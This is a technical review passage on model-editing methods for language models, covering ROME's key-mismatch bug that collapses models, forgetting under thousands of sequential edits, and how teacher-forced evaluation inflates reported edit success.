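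GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse on nearly the same edits. The follow-up paper found that none of the 21 edits that collapse Llama2-7b collapses either of them. GPT-2 XL's 77 collapses and GPT-J's 85 must therefore all come from the remaining 86 edits, so 76 edits must collapse both. The subject of the edits that collapse Llama2-7b usually ends with a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." and "Bandai Co., Ltd."

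The pattern may also explain why ROME caused no collapses in GPT-J on zsRE, the older dataset. The prompts in zsRE are questions, which rarely begin with the subject.

To get more hard cases, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a description of the pattern and 30 examples, and had it write new false facts about well-known single-word subjects. One of these, "France is famous for the Pyramids", raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 10,935. The team applied 1,392 such edits to GPT-2 XL one at a time with ROME, and 469 of them raised its perplexity above 1,000. Those 469 became the HardEdit dataset. The pattern therefore makes a collapse far more likely, at about one edit in three instead of one in 285. One reason most of these edits did not cause a collapse may be that a single word can consist of several tokens.

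They also applied the 107 HardCF edits one after another, and did the same with 107 ordinary edits. On the hard edits, nearly every combination of model and method collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, with a final perplexity of 72.9, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND did badly on both sets, so their problems aren't limited to the subjects in HardCF. ROME was much more sensitive to the choice of edits. It left Llama2-7b at a perplexity of 37.5 after the ordinary edits and 119 billion after the hard ones.

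### The fault in ROME's update

The follow-up paper and *Rebuilding ROME* traced the collapses independently to the same fault, a mismatch between ROME's published equation and its released code.

ROME changes one weight matrix, W, so that the key for the subject produces a new value, v*. To make the edit work in different contexts, it puts several random pieces of text in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys to get k. A second matrix, C, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text.

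ROME looks for the new matrix W′ that sends k to v* while disturbing the ordinary keys as little as possible. The solution has the form W′ = W + auᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k and a is a vector still to be found. Requiring W′k = v* gives a = (v* − Wk) / (uᵀk), so the published update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The numerator on the right is a matrix and the denominator is a single number. Multiplying by any key x shows what the edit does to other text:

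W′x = Wx + (v* − Wk) × (uᵀx / uᵀk)

The last fraction is the share of the intended change that x receives. It is 1 for the subject's key k and should be close to 0 for unrelated keys.

Gupta and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the method's mathematics and found none. They then found that the code uses two different keys. It still computes u from the averaged key k, but in two other places it uses k₀, the key for the prompt without any text in front:

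W′x = Wx + (v* − Wk₀) × (uᵀx / uᵀk₀)

This makes little difference if k₀ is similar to k. If the two keys differ enough, uᵀk₀ can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update very large.

Yang and colleagues found that the average size of this denominator in GPT-2 XL was 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for collapsing ones. The numerator differed much less, with an average norm of 79.91 for ordinary edits and 168.55 for collapsing ones. Dividing these averages gives an update roughly 500 times as large for the collapsing edits.

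Suppose uᵀx is 0.1 for an unrelated word. After an ordinary edit, the word receives 0.1/9.60, or about 1%, of the intended change, compared with 0.1/0.04, or 250%, after a collapsing edit. Every token the model processes passes through this matrix, so the damage affects all text, not only text about the subject.

The equation also shows why edit success cannot detect the problem. When x is k₀, the fraction is exactly 1 however small the denominator is, so W′k₀ equals v*. The matrix therefore returns the intended value for the edited prompt even when the edit has ruined its output for other prompts.

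### Why the first token matters

In models such as GPT-J, each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it, so the first token can draw only from itself. When "Twitter" starts the prompt, k₀ is the key of a first token, but k is an average of keys from later positions because random text precedes the prompt.

In GPT-2 XL, the keys for first tokens differ from those for later tokens and cluster tightly, whatever the word. At the edited layer, their average distance from their common centre is 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. Subjects with several tokens avoid the problem because ROME uses the key at the last token.

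In the follow-up paper, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they put random text in front of the collapsing prompts, which brought the unusual keys back into the normal range. Second, they tested Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, which normally survive the edits that collapse GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The software for these three models inserts a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject is never the first token. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too.

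*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) checked the pattern on three new edits of GPT-2 XL. An edit placing China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first token of the prompt, raised perplexity about 50-fold. Making Paris the capital of Germany did no such damage, because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt. An edit about Sri Lanka put the subject first but was also harmless, because "Sri Lanka" is more than one token. The three edits concern different facts, so they are a weaker test than adding or removing text around the same fact.

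It is less clear why first tokens have such unusual keys. The cause could be that they have no earlier tokens to draw on, or it could be their position encoding. Yang and colleagues gave the first token the position encoding of the second. This reduced average perplexity after collapsing edits of GPT-2 XL from 19,878 to 1,398 but did not help GPT-J or Llama2-7b, so position is at most part of the cause. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can draw on every other, the first token was not unusual. That fits the first explanation, though T5-3B differs from the other models in many other ways.

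The full-stop cases in Llama2-7b remain unexplained. Their denominators are also very small (0.01, against 2.63 for ordinary edits), but their subjects are not first tokens. Yang and colleagues did not pursue these cases because they are very rare and do not collapse the other models, including the newer Llama3-8b.

### The corrected versions

Both groups corrected ROME by using the averaged key k throughout. Gupta and colleagues call their version r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues call theirs C-ROME. With C-ROME, the edits that had collapsed GPT-2 XL produced a maximum perplexity of 70.7, close to the original model's 68.8. The follow-up paper lists the maximum for the old code as 26,085 in one table and 179,186 in another, but either value indicates a collapse.

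However, C-ROME mostly failed to make these edits. It succeeded on 5.2% of the hard cases for GPT-2 XL (4 of 77), 30.6% for GPT-J and 18.7% for Llama2-7b, compared with over 90% of ordinary edits. The published equation explains why. The test prompt has no text in front, so its key is k₀, and the edit makes only uᵀk₀ / uᵀk of the intended change there. That share is about 0.4% if uᵀk₀ is 0.04 and uᵀk is near 10, as in ordinary edits. The mismatch between the keys no longer destroys the model, but it keeps the edit from working on that prompt.

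Yang and colleagues solved this by putting one of the random texts from the editing stage in front of the test prompt as well.

| Model | C-ROME on hard cases | With text in front | Paraphrases, with text in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% | 16.9% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% | 32.9% |
| Llama2-7b | 18.7% | 91.3% | 29.4% |

This solution is awkward in practice because someone who types "Twitter was acquired by" will often get the old answer unless the software adds unrelated text first. Even with the added text, the edits work for only a minority of paraphrases, while ordinary C-ROME edits work for 42% to 50%.

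Gupta and colleagues tested r-ROME on 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J. Edit success was 99.7%, against 99.9% for the original code, while locality rose from 75.8% to 80.6%. They do not report separate results for edits that collapse the model under the original code. At GPT-J's collapse rate, 5,000 edits would include about 19 of these, and failing on all 19 would lower r-ROME's edit success by only 0.4 points, so the average would barely reflect them. The gain in ordinary edits did not extend to GPT-2 XL, where r-ROME's combined score for edit success, paraphrases and locality was slightly lower than the original code's.

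Gupta and colleagues also tried using the bare key k₀ everywhere, a version they call p-ROME. This prevents the mismatch too, and the edit works on the bare prompt. But p-ROME generalises less well than r-ROME, with a paraphrase score of 88.7% on GPT-2 XL, compared with 95.8%.

The correction matters most in sequential editing, where one collapse spoils all later edits. A random sequence of 1,000 edits to GPT-J has about a 98% chance of including at least one that collapses the model. After 5,000 sequential edits, edit success was 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with r-ROME, although the model's general abilities still declined gradually with r-ROME.

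The size of the update can also warn of collapse. Researchers can compute the denominator and the norm of the update before they change any weights, so this check takes less compute than measuring perplexity. Edits that cause collapse fall clearly outside the normal range. In Benz and colleagues' example, the China edit was outside that range by three orders of magnitude on both measures.

### Reversing an edit

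A collapse would matter less if a second edit could undo it. To test whether one edit could reverse another, Caddeo and colleagues made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits with ROME in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. After each one, they used ROME again to replace the new object with the original, rather than restoring a saved copy of the weights.

For most edits, the second edit restored the old answer and perplexity barely changed. In GPT-2 XL, the first edit raised median perplexity by less than 0.01%, but in the worst case perplexity rose about 80,000-fold. Four of the 1,000 edits (0.4%) collapsed the model, a rate that agrees with the earlier counts. Edit success was 100%, so that metric did not detect any of the four collapses.

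The same four edits collapsed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and reversing them did not repair either model. The table shows perplexity averaged over both models.

| Prompt | Change | After the edit | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is a twin city of | Warsaw → Istanbul | 1,380,000 | 75,000 |
| Moscow is a twin city of | Amsterdam → Miami | 1,610,000 | 418,000 |
| Arthur is located in | Illinois → California | 27,600 | 17,800,000 |
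| Bay, which is located in | Philippines → Italy | 19,300 | 124,000 |

The position of the subject explains these collapses better than the type of relation does. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the relation type may be responsible, since twin cities and locations connect many places and a change could spread through those connections. But all four subjects are single words at the start of the prompt, and HardCF also contains edits about software makers and television channels that collapse the model.

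The update equation also suggests why reversal fails. The keys come from a part of the network before the edited matrix, so the first edit does not change them. If ROME uses the same random texts again, the second edit has the same tiny denominator. Suppose that it aims for a value v₂. The combined effect of the two edits is then

W″x = Wx + (v₂ − Wk₀) × (uᵀx / uᵀk₀)

The damage would disappear if v₂ equaled Wk₀, the original value. But ROME searches for a value that makes the old answer likely, and many values can do that. The small denominator magnifies any difference between v₂ and Wk₀, which can leave the model better or worse than before the reversal. Subtracting the first update from the weights, or reloading a saved copy, would avoid this problem.

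*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single trained mask on the edited weights can reverse edits made with different methods and in different kinds of model. Its analysis suggests that editing suppresses the original facts without erasing them.

Caddeo et al. and Benz et al. both ran ROME through EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. Their models collapsed in the same pattern that the original fault produces, which suggests that their versions of the library still contained the fault two years after two other groups had published corrections.

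## Thousands of edits in sequence

Most single edits do little harm, but keeping a model up to date takes many edits, each applied to the weights left by the last. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta and colleagues drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact edits and applied each sample, one fact at a time, to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit was meant to overwrite an earlier one.

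They scored each new edit on edit success, paraphrases and locality. About every ten edits, they also checked how many earlier edits the model had forgotten and tested it on four language tasks. The model had to judge whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences were paraphrases, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a sentence was acceptable English. Each task had 200 examples, split evenly between the two possible answers.

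The team avoided zsRE, a dataset of questions, because edits made with it often work only when the prompt is a question. After a ROME edit taught GPT-2 XL to answer that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. About 70% of successful zsRE edits failed when the prompt was a sentence to complete.

### Gradual and abrupt forgetting

With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded for the first hundred edits or more, but locality fell steadily, the model forgot a slowly growing share of earlier edits, and its task scores slipped. Then it suddenly forgot nearly all its earlier edits, new edits began to fail, and its scores on all four tasks dropped to zero. This breakdown happened after as few as 100 edits or as many as 1,000, depending on the sample. Gupta and colleagues call the slow decline gradual forgetting and reserve "catastrophic"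 for the breakdown, although catastrophic forgetting usually means both.

A score of zero is worse than guessing, which would score around 50% on balanced examples. The tasks used the F1 score, which combines how many of the positive cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are right, so a model scores zero only if it never gives a correct positive answer. These models had either settled on the negative answer or stopped giving usable answers. Text from a broken GPT-J makes the second explanation more likely. One continuation just repeated "CBS", and another, about tourist attractions, strung together commas, "and" and "Syrian aid". A third repeated "Finnish" and then recovered for a sentence about Finland's national broadcaster.

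To find the cause of the breakdown, Gupta and colleagues took the edits that had triggered it and applied them to unedited models, which also broke down. On average, these disabling edits moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ versus 8.2 × 10⁻⁷). ROME produces such edits because of a faulty denominator, which r-ROME corrects. The correction removes the abrupt phase but leaves the gradual one.

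MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, lasted longer than ROME when applied one fact at a time. GPT-J broke down after about 1,400 edits and GPT-2 XL after about 4,000. The facts that triggered the breakdown did not cause one when they were edited in first. The damage had built up over the whole sequence, so correcting ROME's formula would not prevent it. MEMIT also made GPT-J forget only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. GPT-J kept its task scores until the breakdown, while GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it broke down.

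Models edited with constrained fine-tuning did not break down abruptly, but they retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time. MEND failed within 100 edits, after which the models had forgotten every earlier edit and scored zero on the tasks.

### How many edits a model survives

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues compared six methods by how long a model's general abilities lasted. Besides the methods already described, they tested PMET, which is a variant of MEMIT, and GRACE, which stores edits in an added module. The table shows MMLU accuracy for Llama2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing.

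| Method | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| GRACE | 38.2% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KN | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because the models had to write their answers, and a model that writes nothing readable gets no credit. Li and colleagues conclude that most methods can make only a few dozen edits without loss. The limit depends on the model as well as the method. PMET left Llama2-7B intact after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's score to zero after 20.

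Some of these results conflict with other experiments. MEND left GPT-2 XL's scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, whereas Gupta and colleagues saw the same model fail within 100. Li and colleagues did not report edit success, so their MEND edits may have barely changed the model. ROME's results for Llama2-7B are also much worse than those in the experiments on single-edit collapse, where the model still had normal perplexity after 107 ordinary edits in a row. Different code or a different choice of facts could explain the gap.

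Answers to one maths problem illustrate the damage. The model had to find a program's total downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. Unedited Llama2-7B correctly answered 366, as did the model after ten ROME or MEMIT edits. After 50 ROME edits, it restated the problem fluently but concluded "So 3 * 3 = 9. The answer is 9." After 100, it no longer gave a readable answer.

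After 50 MEMIT edits, the model left out the first month and answered 306. This single error is weak evidence of decline, because accuracy on the whole set of maths problems had not fallen (15.1%, against 14.4% before editing). After 100 edits, the model answered 126, and accuracy on the whole set had fallen to 9.9%.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose less, but their results barely support this. They tested six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. All six scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU before editing, so they had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. After ten ROME edits, the model with 1 billion weights still scored 25.5%, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion scored below 3%. The MEMIT results for two of the sizes are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

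The evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, helps a model withstand edits. After 50 ROME edits, Mistral-7B fell from 62.3% to 38.6% on MMLU, while its instruction-tuned version fell only from 53.5% to 41.2%. But after 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned version scored zero and the base version 24.6%. For Llama2-7B, the base and chat versions have nearly identical ROME results, even in mathematics, where the unedited chat version was clearly better, so the tests may have used the same model twice.

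### The muting effect

Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL models answered every input with an empty string or random characters after 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. They don't show any of these outputs, but they use the same term for earlier failures, including Llama2-7B's after ten KN edits. When given a problem about downloads, that model repeated "in the English" and mixed in strings of "C*C".

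Scores that detect repetitive loops miss empty answers. An empty string has no n-grams, so its entropy is undefined and its repetition count is zero, the best possible score. A program that skips empty answers when it averages entropy will leave out the worst failures unless researchers count those answers separately.

### Safety scores of damaged models

Li and colleagues report that even a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, yet some of their safety scores rose after 100 edits. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies statements as hateful or not. The table shows how ROME edits changed ToxiGen scores, with MMLU scores for comparison.

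| ROME edits | Llama2-7B: MMLU | Llama2-7B: ToxiGen | Mistral-7B: MMLU | Mistral-7B: ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 42.8% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 49.8% | 0% | 56.7% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from disruption of the models' knowledge, and their scoring method supports this. For the two safety tests, they compared the probabilities of the listed answers instead of having the model write one. Even a model that can no longer write therefore gets an answer to every question, and some are right by luck.

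Many collapsed models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model labeled every statement hateful and another labeled every statement harmless. With KN, Llama2-7B scored 43.33% after ten edits, 56.67% after 50 and 100, and 43.33% again after 500, while its MMLU score was zero throughout. It probably gave every ToxiGen statement the same label at each of these points, and that label changed twice.

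PMET's ToxiGen score for Llama2-7B also rose after 100 edits, although the model still performed well on MMLU. This does not count against the explanation, because PMET's safety scores are nearly identical to ROME's up to 100 edits and may have been copied by mistake.

The falling scores do not show that editing harms safety in particular. After 50 ROME edits, the chat version of Llama2-7B fell from 30.2% to 25.0% on TruthfulQA, but also from 45.2% to 27.0% on MMLU. After 50 MEMIT edits, which left its MMLU score intact, its TruthfulQA score fell by two points, a small drop for a test of 817 questions.

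A damaged model could look much safer on a test that counts harmful answers. A model that returns only empty strings would get a perfect score, even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A safety score for an edited model therefore means little without a capability score and a count of readable answers.

### Why small losses add up

Gupta and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to drift. A network's layers learn to work together during training, and each edit moves one layer further from the weights the other layers rely on.

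*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* measured this drift in one layer of GPT-J over 10,000 MEMIT edits. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, rose 199-fold, from 105.5 to 20,947, while the sum of the weights' absolute values rose less than sixfold. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so a small share of very large weights must account for most of the norm's growth.

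Edits also interfere with one another. In ROME's published equation, an edit passes on a fraction of its intended change to every other key. If edit i aims for a change rᵢ, a key x receives the following after N edits:

total change = r₁(u₁ᵀx / u₁ᵀk₁) + r₂(u₂ᵀx / u₂ᵀk₂) + … + r_N(u_Nᵀx / u_Nᵀk_N)

Suppose each fraction is 1% and the intended changes are equally large. The total equals one full edit after about 10,000 edits if the changes point in random directions and partly cancel, but after only 100 if they all point the same way. If the key x belongs to an earlier edit, this buildup can make the model forget that edit, even though the later ones concern other subjects.

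### Dominant and weak directions

The spectral analysis asks which changes do the most harm. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along a direction q, multiplies it by a number σ, and outputs the result along a direction p. The parts with the largest σ are dominant.

The researchers rebuilt weight matrices in LLaMA3-8B from only their dominant parts. The parts making up the top 5% of the σ total recovered about 63% of the model's performance on four language tasks. The rest of the network was intact, so some of this performance may not have depended on those parts.

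They then added random noise of the same overall size to different groups of parts. Noise in the dominant groups did far more damage than noise in the weakest ones. But each group made up an equal share of the total σ, so the dominant groups contained fewer directions and each direction received more noise, which could explain some of the difference.

To test real edits, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and task scores held up at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost collapsed by round 20. The dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the originals. A broader measure, the similarity between the dominant part of the matrix and its original, dropped sharply only after about round 15. Task scores were already falling by then, so this measure would give a late warning.

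The same researchers propose REVIVE, which removes every component of an update that involves a dominant input or output direction. After 10,000 edits, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their task performance. This supports the idea that changes to the dominant directions cause the damage. But in the GPT-J test, REVIVE also held the L2 norm to 163 instead of 20,947, so the benefit may have come from limiting the size of the changes. A matched control that shrank every update by the same amount, whatever its direction, would help separate the two explanations.

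Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the weakness in the activations instead. Some directions there carry almost no signal, so even a small change is large by comparison. For each direction they compute

R = |change caused by the edit| / typical size before the edit

A value above 1 means that the change exceeds the normal signal. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a high R does not by itself imply failure. A large relative change may not affect the model's answers if it is in a direction that carried almost no signal. With ROME, higher R went with lower edit success (rank correlation −0.86). But R rises and edit success falls as edits accumulate, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. With AlphaEdit, Ren and colleagues found no clear correlation.

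### How AlphaEdit works

AlphaEdit tries to confine edits to directions that ordinary text does not use. It has four steps:

1. Run ordinary text through the model and collect the keys that reach the edited matrix as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how strongly these keys use each direction.
3. Build a projection matrix P that removes the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold and leaves the others unchanged. For an ordinary key k₀, Pk₀ is then close to zero.
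4. Find an update Δ and multiply it by P before adding it to the weights, so that W′ = W + ΔP.

For an ordinary key, this gives

W′k₀ = Wk₀ + ΔPk₀ ≈ Wk₀

so the matrix returns nearly the same output as before. The directions that P keeps form the null space, so called because an ordinary key has almost no component there.

Suppose keys have only two numbers and all ordinary keys lie along (1, 0). P then sets the first number to zero. A new fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), and the update can use the second number without affecting ordinary keys. But if the new key is (0.99, 0.14), only 0.14 of it remains, and the weights must change about seven times as much as they would without P. Protecting ordinary keys therefore requires larger weight changes when the new key resembles them.

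AlphaEdit chooses Δ to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖ΔPK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, E the changes in output that those facts need, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The three terms make the new edits work, protect the earlier edits and keep the update small. Keeping the update small is called regularization, and λ sets its strength.

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's performance depends mostly on regularization. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so P left almost everything unchanged. Switching off the projection had little effect on edit success, paraphrases or locality over most of the range of λ, but changing λ had a large effect, and performance collapsed when λ was too low. When they lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, locality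 improved but edit success fell sharply, as we would expect from the two-number example.

This comparison covered only the standard editing scores, so it does not show that the projection is useless. A few dozen directions could still matter for general abilities if ordinary text uses them heavily.

### Results from 2026

FisherEdit drops the projection and instead penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. It estimates each weight's importance from how much a small change in that weight affects the model's error on 1,000 MMLU questions. On CounterFact, its average score across edit success, paraphrases and locality was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's on three models. Because the method uses MMLU questions to decide which weights to protect, MMLU is a less independent test of its side effects.

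*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that insert whole passages of text. It swaps the roles of AlphaEdit's two protections, using a projection to protect earlier edits and a penalty to protect ordinary knowledge. The penalty is higher for directions that ordinary keys use more. Each edit uses up some of the directions available for later ones, so the capacity is finite.

The table compares how long general abilities lasted in three of the 2026 studies. RECT and MOSE are other methods designed to limit damage from sequential edits, and AnyEdit is a method for long passages.

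| Study | Model and tasks | Edits | Near zero | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVIVE | LLaMA3-8B, language tasks | 10,000 facts, 100 at a time | MEMIT and RECT by 3,000 edits, AlphaEdit by 8,000 | Methods combined with REVIVE |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, language tasks | 500 passages, one at a time | AnyEdit and RECT by 100, MOSE by 500 | ManiEdit |
| Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematical reasoning | 100 facts | MEND by 10, ROME and RECT by 100 | AlphaEdit |

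The edit counts are not directly comparable. In the REVIVE study, 3,000 edits required only 30 changes to the weights, because each change covered 100 facts. A passage also contains more information to store than a single fact, which may be why RECT failed after far fewer edits in the ManiEdit study.

How well a method seems to hold up also depends on the dataset. After 10,000 edits of LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT had an edit success of 62.3% on CounterFact but 0.08% on zsRE. CounterFact compares two answers, so a broken model can pass about half the time by chance, while zsRE normally requires the model to produce the right answer. AlphaEdit still reached 90.6% on zsRE, but on CounterFact it passed only 56.9% of paraphrase tests, and the n-gram entropy of the model's text fell from 635 before editing to 506. Turning about a quarter of the passages into two-word loops would cause the same drop.

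After 500 edits, ManiEdit's scores on three language tasks stayed within about one point of the original, while MOSE's fell to near zero. A test of only the edited passages would have missed this drop, because after 500 edits MOSE could still reproduce them almost as well as ManiEdit. On one benchmark, MOSE scored 75.1 for similarity of meaning to the target text, and ManiEdit scored 76.6.

AlphaEdit did best among the weight-editing methods that Ren and colleagues tried on the DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The edited model's maths accuracy barely changed after 100 edits, but its score on unrelated factual questions fell from 15.5% to 8% after sequential editing. Edit success was only 46%. Ren and colleagues scored complete written answers and found that an edited model could begin with the new fact and then return to the old one as it reasoned. In other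 cases it gave a made-up explanation to make its reasoning fit.

AlphaEdit's good result on mathematics does not extend to every model. In the study of how edited models judge evidence, a Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit fell to chance level. Masked diffusion models have shown little loss so far, but the 2,000 edits to LLaDA described earlier were made simultaneously. They show that the model can absorb many facts at once, but are weaker evidence of how it handles repeated changes to its weights.

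Most of these comparisons come from researchers who are proposing a new method, as with REVIVE, FisherEdit and ManiEdit. They choose the models, the datasets and the settings for the competing methods, and their own method performs best. Ren and colleagues evaluated existing methods, but their best performer, SCR, which looks up new facts in stored text instead of changing the model's weights, appears to come from some of the same researchers. The failures that several groups report, such as MEMIT's collapse in long sequences, are therefore better established than the success of any one remedy.

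## How the method of testing hides damage

Standard tests of edit success never have the edited model write an answer by itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave edited models such a test and then let them answer the same questions freely. Average edit success fell from 96% to 39%.

For this comparison they built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 general-knowledge questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Each edit taught a model the answer to a question it had got wrong. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, starting from the original model for each edit. They used the corrected ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, a version of fine-tuning called FT-M, and WISE, which stores edits in a second memory and routes each question to one of the two memories.

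The two tests differ in four ways:

| Choice | Standard test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question used for the edit | The question after an instruction to answer it |
| Earlier answer tokens | The correct ones (teacher forcing) | The model's own |
| Where the answer ends | At the length of the correct answer | At a full stop, a line break or the model's own end marker |
| Score | Share of tokens that match | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

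Switching tests also lowered edit success from 96% to 44% on zsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact, so the questions in QAEdit did not cause the fall.

### One wrong token

Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each part of the answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", is one token. The edited model first predicts "Albert". Teacher forcing counts that token as wrong and replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next one. The model then predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen", so it scores 67% for matching two of the three tokens. In normal use, the model would have continued from "Albert", probably with "Einstein", and given a wrong answer.

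Small error rates also compound over the length of an answer. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time when the text before it is correct scores 90% under teacher forcing. If the errors are independent, it writes a whole three-token answer correctly only 73% of the time (0.9³), and a ten-token answer only 35% of the time.

Incoherent text is especially easy to miss because it builds on itself: a model's repeated output becomes part of its input, which leads to more repetition. Under teacher forcing, the input contains only correct text, and here the test ends after three tokens, before a loop could show.

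But teacher forcing cannot give a perfect score to a wrong answer. If the model's top choice is correct at every step, the model would write the same tokens on its own under greedy decoding, which Yang and colleagues used. Teacher forcing inflates scores by giving credit for partly correct answers and leaving out whatever the model would write after the answer.

### Prompt, scoring and cut-off

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the four choices in experiments on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above.

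| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model's own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Natural ending | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

The paper attributes most of the inflation to teacher forcing and the cut-off. When the prompt includes the instruction, removing either one lowers the score by about 20 points on average. When the prompt is only the question, having the model continue from its own tokens lowers the score by only 4 points, while letting the output end naturally lowers it by 61, so the cut-off accounts for about nine tenths of the inflation in that case.

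After the cut-off, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, April 1st, but then claimed that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is probably because the edit makes the answer's tokens more likely but doesn't teach the model to stop after them. The instruction helps the model stop. When the model was left to end its answer naturally, FT-M scored 20.2% on the bare question and 52.8% with the instruction.

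GRACE's edits mostly stopped working when the prompt changed. With the instruction in the prompt, GRACE scored 0.3% even when the model could not add anything after its answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE mainly to errors after a correct answer, which fits WISE but not GRACE. WISE fell from 48.2% to 10.8% when its answers could run on.

### Sequential edits under free generation

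After 1,000 sequential edits on QAEdit, average edit success was about 38% on the standard test and 9.3% on the realistic one. The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average across all methods except FT-M, but the results in its table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

The standard test detected the worst failures, with ROME and MEMIT scoring below 12% for all three models. But it missed the damage in models that still got most tokens right. FT-M averaged 95% on the standard test and 40% on the realistic one, and WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat scored 80% on the standard test and 20% on the realistic one.

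FT-M's lead over more elaborate methods was unexpected because fine-tuning had a poor reputation for editing. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier work had applied fine-tuning badly, training on each fact until the model had learned it before moving to the next. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches worked much better.

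The gap persists with newer methods. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, one fact at a time. On MQuAKE, a dataset of linked facts, edit success was 98.6% under teacher forcing and 20.1% when the model wrote its own answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 91.2% and 60.4%. The Qwen model did better on paraphrased questions (38.9%) than on the editing prompts, which were unfinished sentences. Its low score on those prompts may therefore partly reflect how it continues an unfinished sentence rather than whether it has the fact.

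### Locality when the prompt mentions the edit

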